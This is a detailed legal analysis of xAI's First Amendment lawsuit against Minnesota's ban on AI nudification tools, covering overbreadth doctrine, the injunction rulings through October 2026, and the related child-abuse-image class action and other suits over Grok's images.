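### Users who want what xAI forbids, and users who do not

The state's argument is sound for a man who uploads a colleague's photograph and asks for a nude. xAI cannot credibly represent him, and does not want to. But an overbreadth claim rests on the lawful images that a law suppresses, so xAI does not need him to make one. It can point instead to a user who wants a picture of the president in swimming trunks, which xAI is willing to make. Both want the ban struck down so that the user can get the picture and xAI can supply it without risking $500,000.

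xAI's lawsuits against users do not show that it is in conflict with people who want lawful pictures. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* describes one that xAI filed in July against a South Carolina user whom police had arrested for alleged sexual abuse of minors. xAI accused the user of a scheme to "weaponize" its tool "for criminal ends". The suit is over sexual images of real children, which nobody has a First Amendment right to make.

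The fundraiser in *Munson* didn't share all its clients' interests either, because the more it charged, the less money a charity kept. It could still represent the charities because they shared its interest in defeating the limit.

It is less clear whether xAI can defend the rights of a woman who wants a realistic nude of herself. The declaration quoted by the state says that xAI forbids "nudifying real persons", with no mention of consent, while The Next Web describes the company's rules as forbidding nude or sexualized images of people who have not consented. If the rule is absolute, xAI would refuse her request even after winning the case, which would make it a poor advocate for her. Yet its lawyer used such a woman as an example at the August hearing.

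xAI might also settle for a change that does little for its users. The safe harbor it wants for companies that act in good faith would remove much of its risk, but if a platform had to run strict filters to qualify, users might still not get their lawful pictures. This possible conflict seems too slight to disqualify xAI, which has a strong financial reason to attack the ban's definitions as well. A court applying *Munson* would probably let it argue for users whose images it permits.

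### What counts toward overbreadth

In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court said that it strikes down a law for overbreadth only if the law's unconstitutional applications are realistic and their ratio to its legitimate ones is "lopsided". Otherwise, courts deal with unconstitutional applications case by case.

*United States v. Stevens* is an example of a lopsided ratio. The federal government said it would use its law on depictions of animal cruelty only against extreme material, such as videos of dogfights or of people crushing small animals. But the law applied to any picture of killing an animal if the killing was illegal where someone sold the picture. Hunting is illegal in Washington, D.C., so the law covered ordinary hunting magazines and videos sold there. The Court found that the market for those was several orders of magnitude larger than the market for the extreme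 material, and struck the law down. It refused to rely on the government's promise of restraint, which is a problem for Minnesota if it asks courts to trust its assurance that the nudification ban exempts parody.

In *Virginia v. Hicks* (2003), the Supreme Court said that overbreadth claims will rarely, if ever, succeed against laws that do not specifically address speech. Richmond had barred Kevin Hicks from a public housing complex, and he was convicted of trespassing when he returned. He argued that the complex's rules could also exclude people handing out leaflets. The Court rejected his claim because the rules applied to anyone entering without a good reason, whether or not they wanted to speak. *Hicks* would be close to fatal for xAI's facial challenge if a court accepted that Minnesota was regulating only a product feature, but it is much less of an obstacle if the ban regulates pictures.

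*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) sets out how courts decide whether to strike down a whole law under the First Amendment. Florida and Texas had restricted how online platforms moderate what users post. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered mainly feeds such as Facebook's, although the laws might also have applied to direct messages, payment services and ride-sharing apps. A court must first establish which companies and activities a law covers. It must then decide which of the law's applications violate the First Amendment and weigh them against those that don't.

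The Attorney General's Office quotes a stricter standard in one passage, under which xAI would lose if the ban were valid in any circumstances. Courts use that standard for most other facial challenges, but the office accepts elsewhere that *Moody*'s comparison applies here.

### Sorting the images

xAI gains nothing for its facial challenge by showing how many coloring pages or candle advertisements its users make, since the ban does not cover them. The state faults the company for giving no figures on such uses, but the figures that matter are for lawful images that the ban forbids. The table sorts the images it does cover, assuming that they are realistic and show identifiable people.

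| Images | May Minnesota forbid a tool to make them? | Evidence of how many there are |
|---|---|---|
| **Sexual images of children** | Yes | xAI's 73,604 reports to the national clearinghouse in 2026, which include blocked attempts |
| **Obscene images of adults** | Yes | None |
| **Other nudes of adults who did not consent** | Probably, but *Casillas* upheld a law on sharing, not making | None for Grok; the state says about 95% of all deepfakes are nonconsensual and sexually explicit |
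| **Adults put into swimwear or underwear without consent** | Unsettled | Grok's estimated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days include these, but also nudes and invented people |
| **Nudes or swimwear pictures that adults request of themselves** | Probably not, if strict scrutiny applies | None |
| **Satire showing a bare chest or thigh** | Probably not | A few examples in the complaint |

The state's 95% figure, which The Next Web reports from the August hearing, is the closest thing to a ratio in the record. RAINN gave legislators a similar figure, 96% for 2023. If the same proportion held for images covered by the ban, xAI's facial challenge would almost certainly fail. But these figures describe deepfakes in general, and the ban also covers pictures that are not sexually explicit, so the figures are little help in estimating how many edits involve swimwear or bare chests.

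The comparison depends on the legal status of swimwear pictures as much as on their number. Suppose nudification tools make 1,000 images covered by the ban. Of these, 400 are sexual images of children or nudes of adults who did not consent, 500 show adults put into swimwear without consent, and 100 are satire or pictures that people wanted of themselves. If Minnesota may forbid the swimwear pictures, the ban has 100 unconstitutional applications and 900 legitimate ones. If it may not, the ban has 600 unconstitutional applications and 400 legitimate ones. No court has decided whether a state may forbid software from making such swimwear pictures. Even a ratio of 600 to 400 might not be lopsided enough to strike down the ban.

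Nobody has supplied the actual numbers for this calculation. xAI can estimate them better than the state can because it has the prompts and images. It could have reviewers sort a random sample. They could count swimwear and satire fairly easily, but they often couldn't tell whether the person in a photograph had agreed to the edit.

Data from Grok alone would also be incomplete, because a facial challenge concerns every tool that the ban covers, including apps built only to undress people. RAINN's figure of 24 million users in a month suggests that these apps account for a large share of the covered images, and most of what they make is probably nonconsensual nudity. xAI therefore has to show that protected uses of the covered tools outweigh both the misuse of Grok and the nonconsensual images that these apps make.

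### How appeals courts have applied *Moody*

In *GLBT Youth in Iowa Schools Task Force v. Reynolds* (2024), the Eighth Circuit lifted injunctions against an Iowa law that restricted school library books and lessons on gender identity. The trial court had not compared the law's valid and invalid applications, as *Moody* requires. The Attorney General's Office cites two later Eighth Circuit rulings against challengers, *Iowa Safe Schools v. Reynolds* (2026) and *Shamrock Hills v. Iowa* (2026), and similar rulings from the Seventh and Tenth Circuits. It also cites the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) for the rule that challengers must develop a full record of a law's applications.

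The office lists only cases that challengers lost. In an earlier *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit kept part of an injunction against a California law on children's online safety. That part blocked a requirement that companies report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce that risk. The court held that the requirement raised the same First Amendment problem for every company it covered, so the court did not need to weigh one application against another. It lifted most of the rest of the injunction because the trial court had not made that comparison.

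xAI could use the same reasoning about liability without fault. In *Smith v. California*, the Supreme Court did not ask what share of the books in Los Angeles were obscene. The lack of a knowledge requirement affected every prosecution equally. If the First Amendment requires Minnesota to prove fault, the missing requirement is a defect in every case the state might bring, even one over an illegal image. The summary of Kosseff's article suggests that the Eighth Circuit may settle what state of mind AI companies need for liability. A ruling on that point could spare xAI the comparison that it currently lacks the numbers to win, unless the court read the word "allow" to require fault and so saved the ban.

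### A challenge limited to xAI

xAI's fallback is its as-applied claim, that Minnesota may not enforce the ban against it in particular circumstances. The output of undressing apps would not count against it there. The Attorney General's Office calls the claim "easily dispatched" for two reasons.

One objection is that the state may plainly apply the ban when Grok Imagine produces child pornography, obscenity or revenge porn. This does not defeat a narrower claim, because a court could let the state penalize xAI for those images and still forbid a penalty for a satirical picture of a shirtless senator.

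The office's other reason is that xAI does not allege that anyone has unconstitutionally applied the ban to it. The office cites *Phelps-Roper v. Ricketts* (2017), an Eighth Circuit case about protests at funerals. But people can sometimes sue before they are penalized. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court let an advocacy group challenge an Ohio law against false campaign statements because the group faced a credible threat of enforcement. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court also considered an as-applied challenge brought before any prosecution.

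The state's objection is stronger if xAI stays vague about what it wants to do. In *Holder*, the Court could assess the challengers' plans because the challengers had described them. xAI would have to specify the kinds of images it wants to allow and the safeguards it would use. It would also need either a free-speech right of its own or the ordinary form of third-party standing, because *Munson*'s looser rule is for overbreadth claims. *Craig* may therefore matter more to the fallback than to the main claim.

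An as-applied victory might protect xAI only when it makes satire, or when the picture shows no nudity. xAI could follow these limits fairly easily because it could examine the picture itself. Protection for consensual images would help xAI less unless it had a reliable way to check consent. A court could instead require proof of fault before penalizing xAI, which would let the company restore lawful features without paying a penalty every time its filters failed.

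*Brockett v. Spokane Arcades* (1985) supports blocking only part of the law. Washington State had defined obscene material partly as material that incites "lust", a word broad enough to include normal sexual interest. A federal appeals court struck down the whole law, but the Supreme Court said the lower court should have invalidated it only where "lust" covered protected material. Minnesota law also presumes that the valid parts of a statute can survive without the invalid ones. A court might therefore stop the state from enforcing the ban on images of inner thighs and men's chests but let it keep enforcing the ban on realistic nudes.

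### What would remain for undressing apps

A limited ruling would leave the ban in force against the services legislators most wanted to stop. An app that sells fake nudes of its users' classmates and colleagues would gain nothing from an exception for satire or swimwear, and little from a fault requirement. The state could still seek penalties from the app, and victims could still sue it.

If xAI got the whole law struck down, dedicated undressing apps would benefit too, though not necessarily from the same court order. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) says the Eighth Circuit's October order put the law on hold, but xAI had asked the trial court to bar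 enforcement only against itself. If the order is equally limited, undressing apps still have to comply with the ban. A final Eighth Circuit ruling that the ban is invalid on its face would help them much more, because an app that Minnesota sued in federal court could cite it as binding precedent.

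## What the courts have ruled so far

Courts have ruled four times on whether Minnesota may enforce the ban while the lawsuit continues. xAI lost the first three rulings and won the fourth. None of the rulings decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

| Date (2026) | Court | What xAI asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **31 July** | District Judge Donovan Frank | A temporary restraining order before the ban took effect | Denied |
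| **4 September** | Judge Frank | A preliminary injunction until the lawsuit ends | Denied |
| **By 9 September** | Judge Frank | An injunction until the appeal ends | Denied |
| **2 October** | Eighth Circuit | An injunction until the appeal ends | Granted without reasons |

### The test for a preliminary injunction

A lawsuit over a state law can take years, and by the end the law may have done damage that no court can undo. A preliminary injunction prevents that, but it also blocks a law before anyone has proved that it is invalid. Federal courts in Minnesota weigh four factors, which the Eighth Circuit set out in *Dataphase Systems v. C L Systems* (1981):

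- how likely the challenger is to win the lawsuit
- whether the challenger faces irreparable harm, which usually means harm that money could not make good later
- how that harm compares with the harm an injunction would do to others
- the public interest

The challenger has the burden of proof on all four factors. When the defendant is the government, courts treat the last two as one, because the government's interest is supposed to be the public's. A temporary restraining order is a shorter emergency measure, and courts apply much the same test to it.

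The first factor is harder to meet when the challenger wants to block a statute. Ordinarily, a challenger may need only a "fair chance" of winning, which can be less than even odds. In *Planned Parenthood v. Rounds* (2008), a case about what South Dakota required doctors to tell women seeking abortions, the Eighth Circuit held that a challenger seeking to block a state law must show they are likely to win. The court reasoned that judges should not lightly suspend a legislature's decisions.

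In a free-speech case, the other injunction factors depend heavily on the first, whether the challenge is likely to succeed. If Minnesota's ban suppresses lawful pictures, money cannot compensate for the lost speech, and the public gains little from enforcing an unconstitutional law. But xAI's losses are mostly financial if the ban is valid, and an injunction would leave people unprotected. Judge Frank put off the constitutional question, so he had to weigh these harms without first deciding whether the ban was likely to be valid.

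### Did xAI wait too long?

Governor Walz signed the ban on 7 May. xAI sued 81 days later, on 27 July, and filed its emergency motion on 29 July, three days before the ban took effect. Judge Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota denied the restraining order on 31 July, writing in a two-page order that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". He had asked both sides to agree on a way to preserve the status quo until he could hear the motion on a normal schedule. They did not agree, so he set an expedited hearing for 19 August, and the ban took effect in the meantime.

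Frank relied on an earlier ruling in *Kohls v. Ellison*, the challenge to Minnesota's election deepfake law. In January 2025, another judge of the same court found that the challengers could have sued the day the law was enacted, and counted their delay against them. The Eighth Circuit upheld that ruling in February 2026. Mealey's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reports that Christopher Kohls lacked standing but his fellow challenger Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, had it. The court upheld the denial of an injunction to Franson because she had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for one. Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that this undercut the "sense of urgency that ordinarily accompanies a motion for preliminary relief", according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*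 (2026).

Differences in timing weaken *Kohls* as support for the state. Franson waited about six times as long as xAI, and the law was already in force for most of that time, while xAI sued before it could have owed a penalty. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office points out that xAI identified no irreparable injury during the months it waited, but the ban could not have penalized anyone then.

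The state has a better comparison in Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of future events. That ban was also due to take effect on 1 August, and challengers filed three lawsuits against it between 19 May and 3 June, early enough for full briefing and argument before it took effect. The state cites a ruling in that litigation dated 27 July, the day xAI filed its complaint. xAI could evidently have sued earlier too, and the state describes it as a sophisticated company with ample resources.

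xAI's delay was a stronger reason to refuse the restraining order than to refuse the preliminary injunction. On 31 July, Frank had two days to consider a new technology and several unsettled constitutional questions, and xAI had caused the rush. By September, both sides had filed full briefs and argued the motion in court. The delay could still suggest that xAI was not very worried about the ban, but it no longer forced the judge to hurry.

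### The hearing and the Justice Department's filing

On 18 August, the day before the hearing, the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest. Federal law allows the department to use such statements to protect the government's interests in other people's lawsuits without the government becoming a party. The department compared Minnesota's ban with federal laws against the same type of sexual harm, according to *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (Mealey's, 2026).

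The department argued that federal laws such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act already address many of the same harms more narrowly. It also warned that differing state rules could hold back the AI industry, and that states "must be careful not to impose excessive measures" while the country competes with its adversaries. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* reports that the department did not explicitly ask Frank to grant the injunction.

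The comparison with federal law is relevant to xAI's First Amendment claim because a narrower law could be a less restrictive alternative. But states may generally go further than federal law unless Congress or the Constitution prevents them, so the comparison alone does not show that Minnesota acted unlawfully. Whether federal law overrides the ban is not part of the case, because xAI's only claim is under the First Amendment. The warning about competition between countries is a policy argument that could count at most toward the public interest.

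Some free-speech groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, shared part of xAI's concern and thought some of the ban's language went too far, according to Klasfeld (2026) in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*.

At the hearing, xAI's lawyers asked for exceptions for consent, artistic expression and parody. Janine Kimble, an assistant attorney general, answered that terms of service against nudification are not enough if users can still make the images. Her answer explains why the state wants to hold companies responsible, but it doesn't address satirical or consensual pictures. Frank said he would rule as soon as possible.

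### Judge Frank's September order

Frank denied the preliminary injunction in a 14-page order on 4 September because he found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms "tips steeply" in the state's favor.

On irreparable harm, Frank returned to xAI's delay. "If xAI genuinely feared" such harm, he wrote, the court "does not doubt it would have acted more quickly". xAI had warned of penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and said that it could lose money and users by changing Grok. Frank found that it had not shown these losses were likely to happen soon, according to Ticong. By then xAI had restricted Grok's image tools in Minnesota, which made a penalty less likely.

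The state had argued that any losses to xAI would not be irreparable because they were "readily compensable with damages". This is doubtful, because the Eleventh Amendment generally prevents a federal court from ordering a state to pay damages. xAI is suing Ellison in his official capacity, so it can win an order against enforcement but not compensation for lost customers. In *Iowa Utilities Board v. FCC* (1996), the Eighth Circuit said that the threat of unrecoverable economic loss counts as irreparable harm. But the loss still has to be likely, and the state called xAI's evidence thin.

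Weighing the harms to each side, Frank found "without hesitation" that the equities favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He wrote that lawmakers had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously" to protect people from harm that xAI did not dispute. He described the ban as a direct response to the legislature's conclusion that acting against users after their images circulate is not enough. MPR News reported that he also noted the financial and psychological harm to people in the images.

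As evidence of scale, he cited the estimate of 3 million sexualized images that RAINN had given legislators. That figure overstates the number of fake nudes, but even a far smaller number of real victims could be large enough to weigh against an injunction.

Frank weighed the state's interest in enforcing the ban without deciding whether the ban is probably valid, which weakens his reasoning. Minnesota quotes Chief Justice John Roberts for the view that a state suffers "a form of irreparable injury" whenever a court blocks its laws. Roberts wrote this in *Maryland v. King* (2012), when he let Maryland keep collecting DNA from people under arrest while it asked the Supreme Court to take the case. But he also considered the merits, finding a "fair prospect" that the Court would side with Maryland. A state has a much weaker interest in enforcing a law that is probably invalid.

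Frank's description of the legislature's reasons could help the state later, but he did not rule that those reasons satisfy the First Amendment. He said the constitutional issues "deserve, and will receive, full consideration", according to Gizmodo. He also left open the possibility of a permanent injunction if xAI wins the case.

### Is lost speech irreparable harm in itself?

xAI's answer to all this is that a First Amendment violation is irreparable on its own, so it does not need to prove lost revenue. The classic authority for this argument is *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), in which a Democratic sheriff in Illinois had fired or threatened to fire Republican employees because of their party. The lead opinion said that losing First Amendment freedoms, even for a very short time, is irreparable injury. A majority of the Supreme Court repeated this in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*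 (2020), when it blocked New York's limits on attendance at religious services during the pandemic.

The idea makes sense for a satirist who wants to publish a picture of a senator the week before an election. If a court doesn't allow the picture until a year later, the election is over, and money can't make up for missing the debate.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that any lost speech belongs to xAI's users, not xAI, an argument that depends on the dispute over whether the company may assert their rights. The office also argues that the Eighth Circuit requires proof of irreparable harm even in First Amendment cases, relying mainly on *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026). By the state's account, the trial judge in that case found that the plaintiffs would probably win their First Amendment claim and therefore presumed that they met the other parts of the test for an injunction.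 The Eighth Circuit reversed the injunction, holding that "a separate inquiry into irreparable harm is required" and that the plaintiffs had not supplied enough facts to show it. The court expressed no view on whether they were likely to win.

*Maixner* is hard to reconcile with an earlier decision that xAI can cite. In *Minnesota Citizens Concerned for Life v. Swanson* (2012), a case about reporting rules for groups that spend money on elections, the full Eighth Circuit wrote that once a plaintiff shows a likely First Amendment violation, courts "generally" treat the other requirements as met. A three-judge panel cannot overrule the full court. The two decisions are compatible if *Maixner* means only that a plaintiff needs evidence that the law is stopping someone from speaking, because "generally" allows for exceptions when that evidence is missing.

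xAI has some evidence of this kind in the changes it made to Grok in Minnesota, but both sides can use them. If the harm that matters is xAI's own loss of money, the changes show that it can comply cheaply and avoid penalties, which is how the state sees them. If the harm that matters is lost speech, the changes may be the harm itself, because a satirist in Minnesota can no longer get a picture that Grok would make in Wisconsin.

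*Maixner* would still require xAI to show that some of the pictures it now refuses to make are lawful. xAI's own rules already prohibited nudifying real people, and the ban has taken little from a user who never had permission to make a picture.

Frank's emphasis on delay also fits this argument poorly. A company that waits 81 days may not be very worried about its own revenue, but its users did not cause the delay. If xAI may assert its users' rights, a court has to decide whether the company's delay should count against them. *Kohls* does not settle this because Franson was defending her own speech.

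### The appeal and the October injunction

xAI filed its notice of appeal on the day of Frank's ruling. It then asked him to block the ban until the appeal was over. A party normally has to ask the trial judge for this before it asks the appeals court, although judges seldom grant an injunction they have just refused. Frank denied the request, standing by his findings on delay and harm, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*.

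xAI took the same request to the Eighth Circuit. It disputed that it had delayed and stressed Grok Imagine's protections against nudified images, while Minnesota urged the court to leave the ban in force, MPR News reported. On 2 October the court granted the injunction in one sentence.

An appeals court considers much the same four factors when it decides whether to block a law during an appeal. If the judges applied that test in the usual way, they must have thought xAI had a substantial case and faced irreparable harm. That would mean they disagreed with Frank on the point that decided his ruling. They presumably also saw a difference between xAI's position and those of the challengers in *Kohls* and *Maixner*, who had both lost in the same court that year. The shorter delay and the changes to Grok are plausible explanations, but neither is confirmed.

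The order's one sentence of reasoning supports few other conclusions. The judges may have thought that the ban is probably invalid as a whole, or only that its lack of a knowledge requirement or its definition of "intimate part" raises a serious question. They may have accepted that xAI can speak for its users, or that it has free-speech rights of its own. Or they may have been undecided on most of these questions and wanted to keep xAI from facing penalties of $500,000 per use while they studied them.

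The order also does not bind the judges who will decide the appeal. An early injunction can differ from the final result, as it did in a challenge to Missouri's limits on campaign contributions. In 1998 the Eighth Circuit blocked the limits during an appeal and then struck them down. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), and the limits survived.

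The appeal may also end without a ruling on free speech. The Eighth Circuit is reviewing whether Frank was wrong to deny a preliminary injunction, and appeals courts give trial judges some latitude on that. The court could uphold his decision because of the delay, as it did in *Kohls*. It could also find that he misjudged the harm and send the case back for him to consider how likely xAI is to win. Minnesota and xAI would learn the court's view of the ban only if it assessed that likelihood itself, and that view would be provisional.

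### The state's motion to dismiss

Frank may reach the constitutional issues first. Minnesota moved to dismiss the lawsuit in August, and he wrote in September that he would decide xAI's constitutional claims "in the near future" because the motion puts them "front and center". An appeal over a preliminary injunction does not ordinarily stop the trial judge from proceeding with the rest of the case.

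The motion repeats the main arguments from the state's brief against the injunction. Ellison argues that xAI cannot sue on its users' behalf, that it has no relevant First Amendment interest of its own, and that the ban "survives under any level of scrutiny", according to MLex. Mealey's reports that he also defends the law's focus on child and revenge pornography as constitutional. That description fits the core of the ban but omits the pictures of swimmers and shirtless politicians on which much of xAI's case depends.

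xAI has to show that it will probably win to get a preliminary injunction, but on a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they support a plausible legal claim. xAI's lack of figures on lawful images therefore matters less on the motion to dismiss. It has to allege enough to make its overbreadth claim plausible, but it does not yet need evidence of how many satirical pictures the ban would stop.

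The difference helps xAI less on questions of law. For instance, whether supplying an image generator counts as speech depends mostly on how the First Amendment applies to undisputed facts, so Frank could decide that question without hearing evidence. He would find it harder to settle the whole facial challenge at this stage, because *Moody v. NetChoice* requires courts to compare a law's valid and invalid applications, and the complaint contains little information about the valid ones beyond xAI's reports of illegal material.

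If Frank finds that xAI lacks standing, he will dismiss the case without deciding whether the ban is constitutional. A satirist or another AI company could then bring the same First Amendment claim. If he rules that the ban satisfies the First Amendment, xAI could appeal that decision directly. Either kind of dismissal would probably end the current appeal and the October injunction, because a preliminary injunction lasts only while the lawsuit is pending. xAI would then have to ask for a new injunction.

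If Frank denies the motion, the ban will not automatically fall. The two sides would then collect evidence, and xAI could be required to produce the prompt records that would show how many lawful pictures are at stake.

The October injunction is the latest known ruling as of early December 2026. It is unclear whether Frank has decided the motion to dismiss or whether the Eighth Circuit has scheduled argument. Unless one of the courts has since lifted or changed the injunction, Ellison cannot enforce the ban against xAI while the appeal continues.

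## The child sexual abuse material class action and other suits over Grok's images

The October injunction protects xAI from one Minnesota law, but it does not stop the lawsuits over Grok's images under other laws in several US courts and in London. The most serious of these is *Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp.*, a proposed class action in federal court in San José, California, over child sexual abuse material. Like the Minnesota lawsuit, it depends partly on whether the user, the software or the company made the images. xAI has called itself SpaceXAI since July 2026, but the lawsuits use the old name.

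### The five plaintiffs

Three Tennessee teenagers, each suing as Jane Doe, filed the class action on 16 March 2026. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Jane Doe 1 learned from an anonymous Instagram message that someone she knew had turned ordinary photographs of her, including her yearbook picture, into sexual images. He had posted them on the chat platform Discord along with images of at least 18 other girls and traded them for sexual images of other minors. Police arrested him in December 2025.

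Two more plaintiffs joined the suit in an amended complaint on 7 July. Jane Doe 4, a woman in her twenties from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one photograph of her at about age 11. He died two days after police charged him. Jane Doe 5, from Wisconsin, alleges that a classmate's adult relative did the same with a photograph from her eighth-grade graduation, when she was 14. Both men traded the images online, according to Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms representing the plaintiffs.

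The amendment also changed the teenagers' account of which software made their images. In March, they alleged that the app on the offender's phone relied on Grok. WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* reports that the new complaint says the app relied on tools from Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and adds Stability AI as a defendant. If Stability AI's software alone made the Tennessee images, xAI should not be liable for them, and the case against xAI would depend on Jane Does 4 and 5. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office overlooks this change when it tells Judge Frank that five children are suing over images made with Grok Imagine. It also calls all five plaintiffs children, though at least two are now adults.

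CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that the plaintiffs accuse Stability AI of training an early model on data that contained CSAM, then weakening the safeguards in a later model because users disliked them. Anyone can download and modify Stability AI's models, and the company generally does not see what people do with them. By contrast, the plaintiffs allege that Grok always runs on xAI's servers, even when a customer reaches it through another company's app, so xAI can check each request and picture.

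### What the class action claims

The central claims are under Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain child pornography crimes sue for either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees. The original complaint alleges that xAI produces CSAM when an offender uploads an ordinary, lawful photograph and Grok turns it into an illegal image on xAI's servers. The plaintiffs say xAI then possesses the image while its servers hold it, and distributes the image by sending it to the user.

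Federal law treats an altered picture as child pornography if it makes an identifiable minor appear to engage in sexually explicit conduct, and nudity alone is not enough. The plaintiffs argue that their images qualify because the alterations had only a sexual purpose. Many of the pictures of children in swimwear that Grok posted on X last winter might not qualify, however harmful they were.

Knowledge is the harder element to prove, because each of these crimes requires the defendant to act knowingly and nobody at xAI looks at a picture before the user gets it. The plaintiffs answer that xAI knew what would happen when it let Grok make sexual images of adults, because a model with that ability will inevitably make such images of children too. They say other major AI companies blocked all explicit images for this reason. They also cite instructions xAI published in November 2025, in which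 it told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that the word "girl" does not necessarily imply someone underage.

This is good evidence that xAI took a risk, but knowing that a tool will make some illegal images is not the same as knowingly making a particular one. The Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Twitter v. Taamneh*. The complaint is also inconsistent about safeguards. It alleges that xAI used none of the industry's standard methods, but it lists instructions to the model as one of those methods and acknowledges that Grok's instructions forbid CSAM.

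Jane Doe 4 may have the strongest evidence of xAI's knowledge. In February 2026, xAI reported one of her stepfather's requests to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so by then it had identified a specific user and a specific child. She alleges that the report contained only the original photograph, without the generated images or an IP address to help police locate him, and that xAI did not respond to investigators' repeated requests for his location. The complaint adds that the center had found by early 2026 that police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports because they lacked such information. If so, the large number of reports that xAI cites in the Minnesota case is weaker proof of its diligence than it seems. But the center wrote in March that many companies send such reports because the law does not require more detail.

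The plaintiffs also accuse xAI of profiting from sex trafficking, designing a defective product, acting negligently and creating a public nuisance. Some of these claims do not require knowledge. The original complaint claims strict liability for defective design, so xAI faces a form of liability without fault in California as well as under Minnesota's ban.

### The proposed class and xAI's defense

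The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs someone used to make sexually explicit content with Grok, and a separate class of people harmed through apps built on Stability AI's models. The original complaint put the number of people harmed through Grok at thousands or more. SpaceX has set aside over half a billion dollars for possible losses in these and other cases, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Half a billion dollars would pay about 3,300 victims $150,000 each.

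A judge has to approve a class before the plaintiffs can represent anyone else. If they seek damages, the judge usually must find that shared issues outweigh individual ones. xAI's decisions about safeguards affected every member in the same way. But each member would have to show that Grok, rather than another program, made the images. The Tennessee plaintiffs changed their account of what happened, which suggests how hard that can be. As a fallback, the original complaint asks the court to decide only the shared issues for the whole class.

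Besides damages, the plaintiffs want the court to order stronger safeguards. xAI did not respond to requests for comment from NPR or CyberScoop. It is unclear how the company has answered the amended complaint in court, or whether the judge has ruled on any of the claims. xAI could argue that it did not know about the images, that its users made them, and that federal law shields it from liability for what users do.

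### The other suits against xAI

Several other people are suing over Grok's images, and none of their cases is known to have reached a ruling on whether xAI is liable.

| Who is suing | Where and when (2026) | What they allege | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four adults, as a proposed class** | Federal court in San José, January | Grok made sexualized images of them without consent | In September, the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas |
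| **Ashley St. Clair, mother of one of Musk's children** | Federal court in New York, January | Grok made nonconsensual images of her | xAI is suing her in Texas for filing in New York |
| **A Labour member of the British Parliament** | High Court in London, by June | Grok users made fake sexualized images of her | No known ruling |
| **Two Arkansas families, in separate cases** | Federal court in Arkansas, 23 and 29 July | Grok made CSAM of their daughters, who are under 15 | No known rulings |
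| **A survivor of childhood abuse, as a proposed class** | Federal court in California, August | xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse | No known ruling |

In the adults' class action, three of the four plaintiffs say Grok publicly posted altered versions of photographs they had put on X in the first days of January. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* describes one of the three as a man, though much of the coverage calls the plaintiffs women. The fourth plaintiff says a relative altered pictures of her as a minor, so this case also involves alleged sexual images of a child.

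So far the two sides have fought mainly over procedure. xAI tried to make the plaintiffs use their real names, but Judge P. Casey Pitts refused because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The company then asked him to pause the case during related criminal proceedings or move it to northern Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. It said the three X users had accepted those terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshots of the sign-up screens, and that the man's account dated from 2009, when X's terms did not bind users to later changes. Pitts declined to pause or transfer the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

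xAI is using the same kind of clause against St. Clair. It has asked the Texas court to keep its suit against her alive, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. She calls that suit "jurisdictional bullying", as Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) notes. A clause like this can affect where X's own users sue, but it is much harder to enforce against someone who never had an account, such as a child whose relative uploaded her photograph.

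Unlike the other suits, the August class action concerns Grok's training data as well as its output. The survivor alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse and that Grok then generated new ones with her likeness. She wants a court to order xAI to destroy all the CSAM it allegedly generated, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). She also alleges that xAI trains Grok on its own abusive output, as Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports. If she can prove this, xAI cannot defend itself by saying that users made the images, because the company chooses Grok's training data.

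### xAI's suit against one of its users

On 14 July 2026, a week after the amended complaint in the CSAM class action, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man, in federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what* (Stanciuc, 2026), the case is apparently the first an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output.

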